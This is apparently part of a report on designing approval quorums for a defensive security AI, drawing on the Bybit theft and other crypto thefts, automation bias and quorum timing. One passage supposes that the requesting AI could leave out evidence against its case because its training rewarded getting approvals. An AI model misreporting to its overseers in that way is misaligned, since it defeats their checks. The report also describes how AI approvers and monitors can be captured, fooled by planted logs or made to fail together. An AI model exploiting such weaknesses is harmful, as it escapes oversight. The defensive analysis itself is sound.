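He and Yu, whose example was a panel of AI systems that followed every rule and still approved improper access, build shared misjudgement into the arithmetic of quorums. They keep the usual allowance *f* for captured approvers and add two more. The allowance *e* is the largest number of uncaptured approvers expected to endorse the same bad request. The allowance *u* is the largest number whose answers to a good request will be unusable, because they refuse it wrongly, run out of time or reply in a form that the lock can't match with the others. With *n* approvers and *q* required votes, the gate needs:

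- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that captured and mistaken approvers together can't pass a bad request
- 2*q* − *n* > *f*, so that two conflicting decisions can't both pass
- *q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*, so that a good request can still pass when captured approvers withhold their votes

The second condition excludes mistaken approvers because they still vote only once, while a captured approver may sign two contradictory decisions. If *e* and *u* are both zero, the conditions reduce to the 3*f* + 1 bound for servers.

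He and Yu illustrate this with two invented panels of seven, each with one captured member. The first panel is seven copies of one model, with *e* = 5 and *u* = 2. The first condition requires all seven votes, while the third allows at most four, so no threshold works. The second panel mixes three model families with different prompts and sources of information, and has *e* = 2 and *u* = 1. Only a threshold of five satisfies all three conditions.

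A company may not need the second condition. If four servers already put requests in order and reject used approvals, the approvers don't have to prevent conflicting decisions themselves. With the same allowances as the mixed panel, six approvers and a threshold of four would then be enough.

He and Yu also prove that no rule that only counts votes can guarantee a correct action. A good request and a bad one could receive the same votes, so the gate also needs something that helps distinguish them, such as a fixed check, independent evidence or a measured limit on shared mistakes.

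All of this is still theory. He and Yu describe how a company could estimate *e* and *u* by giving a panel many requests with known answers and recording how many members endorse the same bad one, but they haven't done it. Their estimates would typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if any model, prompt or tool changed. The gate would then fall back on a stricter threshold or on people. If an AI provider updated its model during an attack, every decision could therefore go back to people. The company should keep the versions it uses fixed and calibrate a new one before switching.

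Testing also can't establish very low failure rates. If a panel approves no bad requests in 3,000 tests, it probably fails less than once in 1,000, and a one-in-a-million claim would take about three million tests. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the failure rates life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Attackers also look for requests the panel judges badly, so its average failure rate on routine requests can be misleading.

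### When some of the AI approvers are captured

Prifti and colleagues simulated five automated validators, which check an AI agent's work during software development. Each honest validator was 70% accurate, and the researchers replaced from zero to five of them with captured validators that approved everything. When all five had to approve, fewer than 1% of bad requests passed with up to two captured validators, 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four and 100% with five. Under a majority rule, 2.2% passed with only two captured.

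These rates are low partly because any validator could raise a "blocker", which stopped the request however the others voted. This also let one captured validator stop every good request under every voting rule. Prifti and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a wrongful stop is visible and takes one person's decision to resolve, while a wrongful approval may go unnoticed. That is reasonable for software development, where work can usually wait, but a hospital under attack at three in the morning might not be able to reach that person.

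The simulated honest validators also made their mistakes independently. With four validators captured, the one remaining honest validator passed 14.8% of bad requests. With three captured, 2.2% got past both remaining honest validators, which is 14.8% of 14.8%. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, about 7% would get past both.

### Mixing models, fixed rules and people

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested AI approvers on payments and found that they fail together when they read the same evidence, so a gate should count independent sources of evidence, not votes. As with human approvers, one AI could read the machines' login records while another reads the backup server's log.

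A fixed rule checker is an ordinary program that compares the request with records. It can check that every machine on the list is already in quarantine and has a working backup, and that none of them controls medical equipment. It gives the same answer every time, and nobody can talk it into an exception. But it covers only what its programmers thought of, and it is wrong whenever the records are wrong. Two teams that each write one may also make the same mistake, as the students did. So it works better as a condition every request must meet than as a vote that replaces a missing person's.

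A model can notice things that no rule covers, for example that all forty "infected" machines received a legitimate software update an hour earlier. However, the defensive AI that makes the request is usually built on a model too. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a grader that makes the same mistake accepts the wrong answer. They underrated more accurate models. An approver built on the same model as the defensive AI will therefore tend to miss the errors they share, and a much weaker one may refuse good requests. The approver should come from a different company and be about as capable as the defensive AI.

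People are slower than a model and get tired, but they may make different mistakes. Suppose an AI approver misses 20% of bad requests and a person misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both approvals lets 6% through. That is better than the 8.3% for three AI approvers with Kohli's correlation, even though the person is less accurate than any of the AIs. The advantage disappears if the correlation between the person's mistakes and the AI's is more than about 0.13. The correlation could easily be higher than that if the person reads only the AI's explanation, much as the nurses' primed checks followed the first nurse's answer. The advantage also disappears if the person is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, because 17% then get through.

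None of these studies measured how often people and models misjudge the same security requests, but a company can measure this by planting bad requests. If the two approvers above both approve the same 12 or so out of 200 planted requests, their errors are probably independent. If they both approve the same 26, their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges.

### Which seats should stay human

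An AI approver helps most in cases like the small hospital with two administrators, where one approval gives too little protection and two are too hard to get at night. If the gate requires one AI approver and either administrator, too few administrators are available on only 1% of nights, compared with 19% when both must agree. If each administrator has a 1% chance of being captured, an intruder has about a 2% chance of controlling at least one, and must also get past the AI. The risk of a wrongful shutdown is then 0.02% if the AI is as hard to capture as a person. If an attacker can steer the AI one time in five, the risk is 0.4%, a fifth of what it would be if either administrator could approve alone.

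This works only if the AI approver stays reachable after the hospital disconnects from the internet. It therefore needs to run inside the hospital or, if it runs in a provider's data centre, connect through the gate's separate link.

The table applies the same reasoning to other actions. "Can pause" means an AI approver's refusal holds the request until a person looks into it. That person can overrule the refusal with a written reason, so one captured AI approver can't stop everything, as one did in the simulation.

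| Action | Fixed rule checker | AI approver | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the payroll server offline | Must pass | Can replace the one person when nobody answers | Get a notification and can reverse it |
| Shut down a hospital's network | Must pass | Can fill one of two seats | At least one |
| Wipe forty quarantined machines | Must pass | Can pause | Two, from different teams |
| Disable a hijacked server at a clinic | Must pass | Can pause | Two, one of them from outside the company |
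| Replace or retrain an AI approver | Must pass | No vote | Two, from different teams |

Wiping quarantined machines can wait for people, so an AI approver's speed adds little, and nobody can undo a mistaken wipe. Whether to wipe the clinic's server may depend on something no log records, such as whether it also runs the appointment book. A person can phone the clinic to ask, and can answer to its owner afterwards. Both are good reasons to keep human approvers for wipes even if models become better at judging the evidence they are given.

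Prifti and colleagues propose a similar minimum for software teams. One person oversees the AI agents that produce the work and another oversees those that review it. Each side has its own tools, so the producing side can't approve its own changes. On a small team, one person may hold both roles, but the researchers acknowledge that the separation is then only nominal. The same is true at a company that requires two human approvals to wipe machines but has one administrator giving both on most nights.

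## Showing approvers the action they are approving

Two approvers who check separately give no protection if their screens show the wrong action. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by changing what its approvers saw.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a program that paid out only when enough appointed signers had signed the same transaction. It required three of six signers, according to Cyfrin Updraft, a training site for blockchain developers. S&P Global (2025) reports that senior staff acted as signers. They proposed and reviewed transactions on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe.

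On 21 February the signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. In a livestream two hours after the theft, cited in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that he had signed last and that every signer had seen the correct address. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the signers were actually handing control of the wallet to the attackers, who then emptied it of 401,347 ether and other assets. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korean hackers (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

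The attackers had broken into Safe, not Bybit. Safe and the security firm Mandiant traced the break-in to a developer's laptop, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The developer had downloaded a malicious project on 4 February, 17 days before the theft. The attackers then altered Safe's web page to mislead Bybit's signers but work normally for everyone else, so other customers were unlikely to raise the alarm.

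Bybit (2025) said that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to "totally deceive signers", and that two outside firms it had hired found no break-in at Bybit itself. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation also blamed a compromised Safe developer's machine, though Safe had reason to deny this. The Foundation added that reviewers had found no vulnerability in Safe's wallet contracts or source code. However, Rivas et al. noticed that Safe later added a check that each signature matches the proposed transaction, which suggests that its server hadn't been checking this before.

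The attackers didn't need to steal any keys because the signers used their own, and the wallet program correctly found three valid signatures on the command it received. If each signer had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, a 3-of-6 rule would have had only about a 0.002% chance of letting a wrongful action through. But the risks weren't independent, because the same page could mislead all six signers. Requiring more signatures would have given more people a chance to notice, though each would have read the same false description.

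Accounts differ on whether the signers should have caught the change. Each signer's key was on a separate hardware device with its own small screen. Communications of the ACM reports an analyst's view that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. According to Cyfrin Updraft, Zhou said that he "didn't check fully". Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that most users could hardly have spotted the change, because the devices displayed long strings of code. One field differed from a normal transfer, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January. Trail of Bits' argument is more convincing, because a check that depends on an expert reading code before every signature will eventually fail.

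### Losses under similar rules in 2026

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million to attackers on 1 April 2026. According to the security firm BlockSec, changes needed approval from two of the security council's five members and then took effect immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that council members were tricked into approving transactions weeks before the attackers used them. The research firm Four Pillars thinks the signers probably didn't fully understand what they were signing.

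As at Bybit, Drift's approvers gave real signatures to something they had misunderstood. But the attackers seem to have prepared the deception by winning the trust of Drift's staff, in what Drift called a six-month operation. Drift also said it had removed "compromised wallets" from the council, so the attackers may have broken into signers' devices too. A short expiry time on approvals would have made the plan much harder to carry out.

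In September 2026 about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, left the Liquid Network after 11 of its 15 keys had signed the withdrawal. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* reports that the tokens exchanged for the bitcoin should never have existed. A company involved blamed a software bug, though the cause is not settled. If the company was right, the network's computers accepted a false record, and more signatures from computers with the same bug would not have helped.

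Other losses had different causes:

- Thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance in October, the largest crypto theft so far. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes how they moved from one employee's computer to others through an internal AI tool, and then reached the signing systems. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, writes that Binance's systems signed whatever the attackers wrote. These wallets paid out without a person's approval, so there was nobody to deceive.
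- Chainflip, another exchange, lost $4.86 million in November although its key needed 100 of 150 share-holders. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that the attacker apparently produced a valid signature outside the normal system.
- A wallet built on Safe's software lost $6.45 million the same month. According to CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026), an add-on let one key make payments without the required number of signatures.

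A better display would not have prevented any of these three.

### When the requester also describes the emergency

Bybit's signers knew what they intended to do, so an accurate display could have exposed the altered command. But approvers for a defensive AI usually have no plan of their own to compare with the request. The AI proposes the action and explains why it is necessary, so either the action shown or the reason given could mislead them.

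The command sent for approval may not match its description. A request to wipe forty office laptops might include the controller for a hospital's drug pumps, by mistake or because an attacker changed the list. Or the command may match its description but the emergency may be false, for example if the supposed ransomware is a new backup program that encrypts files. A device that displays the exact command would reveal that the pump controller was on the list, but not that the laptops were healthy.

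An intruder could also create a false emergency by planting log entries that the AI reads. The AI itself might leave out evidence that weakens its case, through poor judgment or because its training rewarded it for getting requests approved. It also controls the timing. Approvers who are told they have four minutes to save the backups are less likely to look anything up, and the four minutes may be the AI's own guess.

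### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with an automated aid. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97%. People who rely on an AI to report emergencies may likewise miss the ones it doesn't report.

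Skitka and her colleagues found in a later study that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice. If two approvers each followed wrong advice 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would follow it only 42% of the time. Training that described the problem reduced this error, but it didn't help people notice what the aid had missed. The crew result is the most relevant one for a quorum, although neither study tested professionals in a real emergency.

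Wrong AI advice misleads experts less often than novices, but still too often. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. A 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi gave a language model's advice on six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the rest.

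Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was right. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide before they saw its answer. This reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses an approval screen by asking its staff which they prefer may therefore pick a less effective one.

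People can also distrust a machine too much, especially after watching it make mistakes, so the aim is to help approvers tell good requests from bad ones, not just to make them more suspicious.

### A display the requester doesn't control

Each approver should read the command on a separate device that decodes the exact data they are about to sign. Neither the AI nor the server that forwards its requests should supply the program that translates the data into plain words. For a wipe, the program would look up each machine in the company's own records and display "39 office laptops, 1 drug-pump controller" instead of forty serial numbers.

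The signing device has to decode the data it is about to sign, because checking the command in a different tool first isn't enough. Marc (2026) points out in *What Blind Signing Actually Means*, a post for a wallet company, that someone can decode and simulate the transaction shown on the web page, find nothing wrong, and still sign something else.

The readable description of a command could also be false. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* proposes that approvers sign the description together with the command. The program that carries out the command then generates the description again and refuses to act if the two don't match. The software that locks a company's laptops could do the same. An error in the code that generates the description would still mislead every approver, and somebody has to update that code for every new kind of command.

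Restricting what the AI can request makes it easier to translate its requests into terms approvers can understand. Rivas and his co-authors argue that Bybit's wallet accepted far more kinds of command than it needed, and that a narrower one would have allowed readable requests. Requests are much easier to display accurately when the gate accepts "wipe these machines" but not "run this script". The drawback is that the AI may need an unlisted command during an unfamiliar attack, and people would then have to carry it out by hand.

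The separate device can also be a weak point. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that owners of more than 300 devices, apparently all from one reseller, lost funds. Researchers found hidden chips and antennas in some of the devices. A company should buy devices directly from the manufacturer and preferably give its approvers different makes, although using several makes costs more in training and support.

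### Checking that the emergency is real

When approvers, human or AI, gather evidence from different sources, the requesting AI must also be unable to alter those sources. Suitable sources include logs that machines send straight to a store the AI can't write to, and a monitoring product from another supplier. An approver who phones the people using the machines should take the number from the company directory, not from the request, because an intruder could otherwise fake both the emergency and its confirmation. An intruder may still have planted log entries on the machines themselves, so a log is better evidence when it agrees with a source the intruder couldn't reach.

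This takes time. In the earlier example of a $50,000 server, once the AI has quarantined it, each extra minute of checking costs about $18 on average, so a minute is worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching a mistake by at least 0.4 percentage points. A phone call is therefore almost always worthwhile after a quarantine, but it's often too slow while the intruder is still doing damage.

The request should also state plainly what happens if the approvers are wrong. The lock should assemble this from the company's records, because an AI that wants approval is a poor judge of its own worst case. For the forty machines, the screen might show:

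- **If you approve and the AI is wrong:** Ward 6 loses its drug pumps for about four hours. Three laptops have no backup, and their files are gone for good.
- **If you refuse and the AI is right:** All forty machines stay in quarantine and their users can't work. The ransomware can't spread from them.

Showing both outcomes keeps the warning from simply pushing people towards refusal. The AI's recommendation and reasons could appear after the approver has read the warning and recorded a first impression. This takes little time, but it depends on accurate records, which many companies don't have. The wording should change with the facts, since people soon stop reading a warning that is always the same.

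For some actions, the company can rehearse the command on a copy first. A trial wipe can reveal that a backup doesn't restore, and a trial of a network change can show which services stop. The rehearsal has to run the exact command that the approvers will sign. At $18 a minute, a half-hour rehearsal costs $540 in delay, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catching a mistake by at least about 11 percentage points. The company has to pay to keep the copy up to date, and a copy of a hospital network won't show what happens to patients. The defender can't rehearse wiping a stranger's server, because it has no copy of it.

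### Planted requests

Planted bad requests can test whether these displays and outside evidence work, as well as whether approvers check separately. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Planting targets may also keep people more alert by giving them something to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 30% of targets when 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when 50% did.

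The planted requests should mislead in different ways. In one, the AI's summary could list office laptops while the separate device lists a server, so anyone who approves it has relied on the summary. In another, the command could be accurate but the machines' own logs show no infection. A third could pressure approvers with a message that appears to come from the chief executive. Approvers should give a reason for each refusal, because otherwise anyone who refused everything would get a perfect score.

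Some planted requests should deserve approval. If a company has one real request a month and plants two bad ones, about 70% of all requests are bad, and approvers may start refusing real emergencies. If it plants one bad and one good request instead, about 36% are bad. If two approvers each spend ten minutes on every planted request, the programme takes eight hours of their combined time a year.

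Twelve bad requests a year is a small sample. A pair of approvers that lets through 22% of bad requests would still reject all twelve about one year in twenty. The company can learn more by pooling results from several years or several pairs, or by planting bad requests for less serious actions, which can be more frequent without raising suspicion.

Approving a planted request produces real signatures, which an attacker could copy and send straight to the laptops. The company should therefore give each planted request a one-time number that every laptop already treats as used. An attacker who could add to the list of used numbers could make the laptops ignore a genuine request, so that list needs the same protection as the list of approvers. The company should tell approvers whether a request was a test as soon as they have voted, so that they can object if a real emergency has been labelled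 as a test. The company shouldn't plant requests during a live attack.

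## Fitting approval into the time available

Phoning a department to check on an emergency takes a few minutes, and a sleeping approver may take longer to answer. Whether a company can safely wait depends on how fast intruders move and on what the defensive AI is allowed to do before anyone answers.

### How fast attackers move

The usual measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine they control to a second one. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds, and the company didn't attribute that case to AI. Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA* (2026) points out that the average covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder reach another machine.

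Attacks run by AI agents can get further in less time. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation that changed tactics 29 seconds after the network blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had copied five password hashes from the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins. In July, another agent completed an attack on a decoy system run by Amazon in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while human attackers issue dozens, and that the agents mostly use techniques defenders already know. These striking cases were picked by companies that sell security products, so they show what is possible better than what is typical.

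The final step can be quicker still. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) notes that ransomware may finish encrypting files in under five minutes. The median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group, which may then deploy ransomware, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so an alert that looks minor can turn serious before an approver opens it.

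Some intruders are in no hurry. Mandiant found that the median time before anyone detects an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. A quorum can spend an afternoon deciding a case like that, provided the approvers don't discuss it on an email system the intruder may be reading.

### How long defenders take

In September 2026, AI agents ran most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit staffed by volunteers. According to Columbus, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response and needed another nine hours to contain the damage. A company with a security team on shift should respond much faster, since the volunteers had to assemble in person, but it is probably common for response to take far longer than detection. *Retrieval-Augmented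 LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* found that even its slowest model analysed five minutes of logs in under two minutes, and notes that human decisions and approval usually take most of the response time. The defence system in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) completed its whole automated response in about six seconds.

Fast analysis can also miss attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had language models sort alerts on a simulated network modelled on Google's published designs. The models typically took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert and dismissed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but they also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. An attack that a model dismisses never reaches an approver. When fixed rules first decided which alerts the model could close, it dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it on three simulated networks, but it dismissed four on three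 new ones. On the first three networks, the whole system found only 61% of the attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day.

The best evidence on real emergency decisions by groups comes from blockchains, where outsiders can see when each action happened. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 emergency interventions, such as freezing stolen funds. Median containment took about 30 minutes when a fixed set of key-holders could act (38 cases), 60 to 90 minutes when a designated council decided (nine cases), and days to weeks when the wider community voted (five cases). Some of the key-holder groups also needed several signatures, so the comparison is partly between groups that were ready to act and groups that first had to confer. The councils were slower than the key-holders but scored higher on containment (54% against 38%), though they probably faced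 different kinds of incident.

### How long a quorum takes to answer

Suppose each approver takes *m* minutes on average to answer, independently of the others, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that an approver who hasn't answered yet is just as likely to answer in the next minute as they were at the start. With *n* approvers working at once, answers arrive *n* times as fast as from one person, so the first takes *m*/*n* minutes on average. After that, *n* − 1 approvers are left, and since the time they have already spent makes no difference, the next answer takes another *m*/(*n* − 1). Adding these waits up to the *k*-th answer gives

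average wait = *m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

If *m* is ten minutes, a 2-of-3 rule takes 10/3 + 10/2, or about 8.3 minutes.

| Rule | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 15 minutes | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 8.3 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 18.3 minutes | 14% |
| 3-of-5 | 7.8 minutes | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 12.8 minutes | 2% |

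A 2-of-3 rule is therefore a little faster than asking one person, because it never waits for the slowest approver. In the earlier example, where an intruder does $1,000 of damage a minute and the AI is right nine times in ten, moving from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 saves $6,000 per request on average. The gate's servers need about half a second to agree, which hardly matters beside these waits.

The formula overstates how much time larger groups save, because every approver needs time to read the request. If each approver spends an average of five minutes noticing the request and then exactly five minutes reading it, one approver still takes ten minutes on average, but a 2-of-3 quorum takes 9.2 minutes and a 3-of-5 quorum takes 8.9. The wait can't fall below five minutes, however many approvers the company appoints. In Canale's simulation, a multi-party approval granted within seconds counts as a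 sign of insider abuse.

Nights are a bigger problem, because everyone is slow at the same time. Suppose that at night each approver has a 30% chance of being unreachable, and those who can be reached take 20 minutes on average to respond. Under a 2-of-3 rule, enough approvers then respond within ten minutes only 19% of the time, compared with 69% by day. An average wait is meaningless here, since some requests never get an answer. A company should set a deadline for each type of action and measure how often its approvers meet it at night.

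The most reliable way to get approval in time is to have approvers who are awake. A company with offices on three continents can send each request to whichever office is open, as long as the people there know the machines. A small hospital can't do that, but it might share night approvers with other hospitals or let an AI act as one of the two approvers.

### The minutes allowed in a nuclear launch

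A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps half that time or less. Detecting the launch, confirming it and reaching the president take up much of that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond.

The Minuteman crews could turn their keys within five minutes partly because they only had to check whether the order was genuine. The president alone decided whether to launch. An approver for a defensive AI has to judge whether the action is right, which takes longer.

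A company can also have a full quorum decide in advance which conditions would justify cutting the factory off from the internet. At three in the morning, two people on duty then only have to confirm that those conditions hold. This is faster than waking five people to debate the decision and probably leads to better decisions, but it requires the quorum to have foreseen the situation.

Pre-delegation goes further by letting someone lower down decide. Eisenhower gave his commanders this authority, which meant they did not have to wait for a president who might be dead, but it also removed the president's check on them. In Britain's narrower version, each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who may open them only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. The prime minister has to write these orders without knowing how the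 war would begin.

Both arrangements depend on the triggering condition being true. In November 1979, an American warning computer falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into it. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and stood down. If a company approves in advance what its AI may do when a condition is met, at least two sources that can't both be wrong for the same reason should confirm that condition.

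### Two quorums that froze stolen money

On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. According to a timeline from the technology site ITC.ua, the attack began at 10:30 UTC, and Cetus's monitoring detected something odd about 10 minutes later. The team found the source after about 23 minutes and closed the main pools of money after about 27. Two hours and 19 minutes after the attack began, Sui's validators (the operators of the computers that process its transactions) started refusing transactions from the thief's addresses.

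This froze about $160 million, but some $60 million had already left. Processing a transaction on Sui takes more than two-thirds of the validators' voting power, so validators with just over a third can block one. But the freeze came after the theft was complete, and it worked because the thief was slow to move the money, as Jakobson points out in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*.

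Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that the validators coordinated with the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, and changed a configuration file without a formal vote. One critic called it a slippery slope to censor transactions over a flaw in an outside application. Others warned that people could abuse the precedent in later incidents, or that regulators could force validators to follow it. Blockworks adds that validators have so much money at stake that a strong suggestion from the Foundation may leave them little choice. The Foundation replied that it can't control validators or block transactions. In any quorum, a hundred approvers who all follow one organisation's lead are more like a single approver than a hundred independent ones.

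The validators froze the money within hours. Returning it was a separate decision that nobody could easily undo, and it took them a week. According to the Sui Foundation, voting opened on 27 May and had to stay open for at least two days. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted in favour, and the Foundation's own stake didn't count. The software change they approved allowed only two transactions, both specified in advance. The money then went to a wallet that needs four of six keys. Cetus, the Foundation and an outside auditor hold two keys each, so no organisation can pay the money out alone.

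The Arbitrum Security Council, which can change the core software of another blockchain when nine of its twelve members sign, made a similar freeze in April 2026. It acted about two days after thieves took about $292 million from a service called KelpDAO on 18 April. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* places the freeze shortly before midnight on 20 April. The council's announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, but that date must be a slip, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already reported the freeze at 12:26 a.m. Eastern time that day.

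Nine of twelve signatures would have taken about 13 minutes if members had answered in ten minutes on average, and less than four hours if they had averaged three hours. Most of the two days probably went on deciding whether to act and building the transaction. The transaction temporarily changed the network's software so that the council could move the thief's money as if it were the thief. Arbitrum contributors prepared it, and the council verified it before signing. A company can save more time by writing and testing its emergency commands beforehand than by requiring fewer signatures.

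People replying to the announcement mostly welcomed the result but objected to the power the council had used to get it. One pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and asked what would stop it from doing so for another purpose. Another complained that nobody had published criteria for when the council may act, or said whether outside authorities had been involved. The council did limit its own control over the money, which only a vote of the wider community can release.

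A fast freeze can also fail if it leaves a route open. Elem and Talmon report that after a theft in November 2025, the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours. The thief used signed permissions to move the money through an address the operators hadn't frozen, and 78.5% of it was lost. A quarantine that blocks a laptop's office network but leaves its mobile connection working would fail in the same way.

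### Acting first and asking afterwards

Approval is fastest when the company gives it in advance. The design in *SENTINEL-RL* pre-authorizes reversible containment, such as quarantine. A second AI agent verifies the evidence before the system acts, and any irreversible change to the network needs a person's approval.

The company gives up a human judgment about the particular case. *OpenSec* (2026) compared how AI models responded to simulated incidents that included planted, misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 began containing machines after looking at 27% of an episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest rate of false positives. These models are old, and the test counted steps, not minutes, but the trade-off between speed and accuracy probably remains. If an intruder isn't spreading yet, the AI should spend another minute checking before it acts.

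Each pre-authorized action should expire, so that a mistaken quarantine doesn't last until somebody remembers it. But the expiry shouldn't be too short. Under the night-time figures above, two of three approvers answer within 30 minutes only 57% of the time, so a 30-minute quarantine would often lapse before they had decided, and an intruder could wait for that. For an office laptop, nine the next morning is a better limit. The AI shouldn't be able to renew the quarantine more than once by itself, because endless renewals would amount to a permanent action that nobody had approved.

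The permission itself should also need regular renewal, though it shouldn't lapse too early. Elem and Talmon describe how Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrency, gave itself the power to pause certain pools of money, but only until a fixed time after each pool's launch. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there, but nobody could pause the older ones because the power had expired. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers lapse only after the system has met security milestones, and that committees be re-authorized regularly. A company might review its AI's permissions every six months. If it misses a review, the AI should fall back to asking one person.

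### One person to stop, several to restart

Some actions are much safer to start than to end. If any one of five approvers can cut the factory off from the internet but reconnecting it takes three, the cut-off has to wait only for the first answer. When approvers each take ten minutes on average, the first answer comes after an average of two minutes and the third after 7.8. Liqwid, a cryptocurrency lending service, gave its core team a "kill switch" that one signature can trigger within 5 to 15 minutes, alongside a committee that needs at least four signatures to pause the service.

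If any one approver can stop the factory alone, an intruder who captures one approver can cause an outage. With five approvers who each have a 1% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 4.9%, while the chance that at least three are captured is 0.001%. The intruder could also stop the factory again each time the others restart it. Once the quorum has reversed an approver's stop, that approver should therefore lose the power to stop the factory alone until somebody has found out why they used it.

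This rule suits the factory, where a needless stop loses an hour's output, but not the hospital's whole network, where stopping it can hurt patients. The rule also suits the defensive AI's own permissions. One person should be able to suspend the AI at once if it starts quarantining healthy machines, but restoring its permissions should require a quorum.

### Counting silence as consent

A veto window, where an action goes ahead unless somebody objects, makes the wait predictable but often no shorter. A ten-minute window is slower on average than a 3-of-5 rule whose approvers each take an average of ten minutes to answer. The window saves time mainly when people are slow to answer, which is also when it protects least. By day, the chance that none of five approvers responds within ten minutes is 0.7%. At night, on the earlier figures, it is 20%, so one action in five would go ahead unreviewed.

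A veto window can catch more bad requests than a quorum rule. If each approver refuses only 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, a 3-of-5 rule catches about 2% of them. If all five read the announcement during a veto window and any of them can stop the action, they catch 52%, provided they judge independently. But each may leave the reading to the other four. A captured approver could also veto everything, so a single objection should send the request to a quorum instead of cancelling it.

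Veto windows fit broad but reversible actions, such as taking the payroll server offline over a weekend. They don't fit wipes, because an intruder who can jam the approvers' phones for ten minutes could keep them from vetoing one. A window can also follow a quorum's approval, which delays the action but gives people a second chance to notice a mistake. This works well for changes to the approver list or reductions in the number of approvals required, which can nearly always wait a day. At Drift, such changes took effect at once, so nobody had the chance to object.

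### Overriding the gate and reviewing it later

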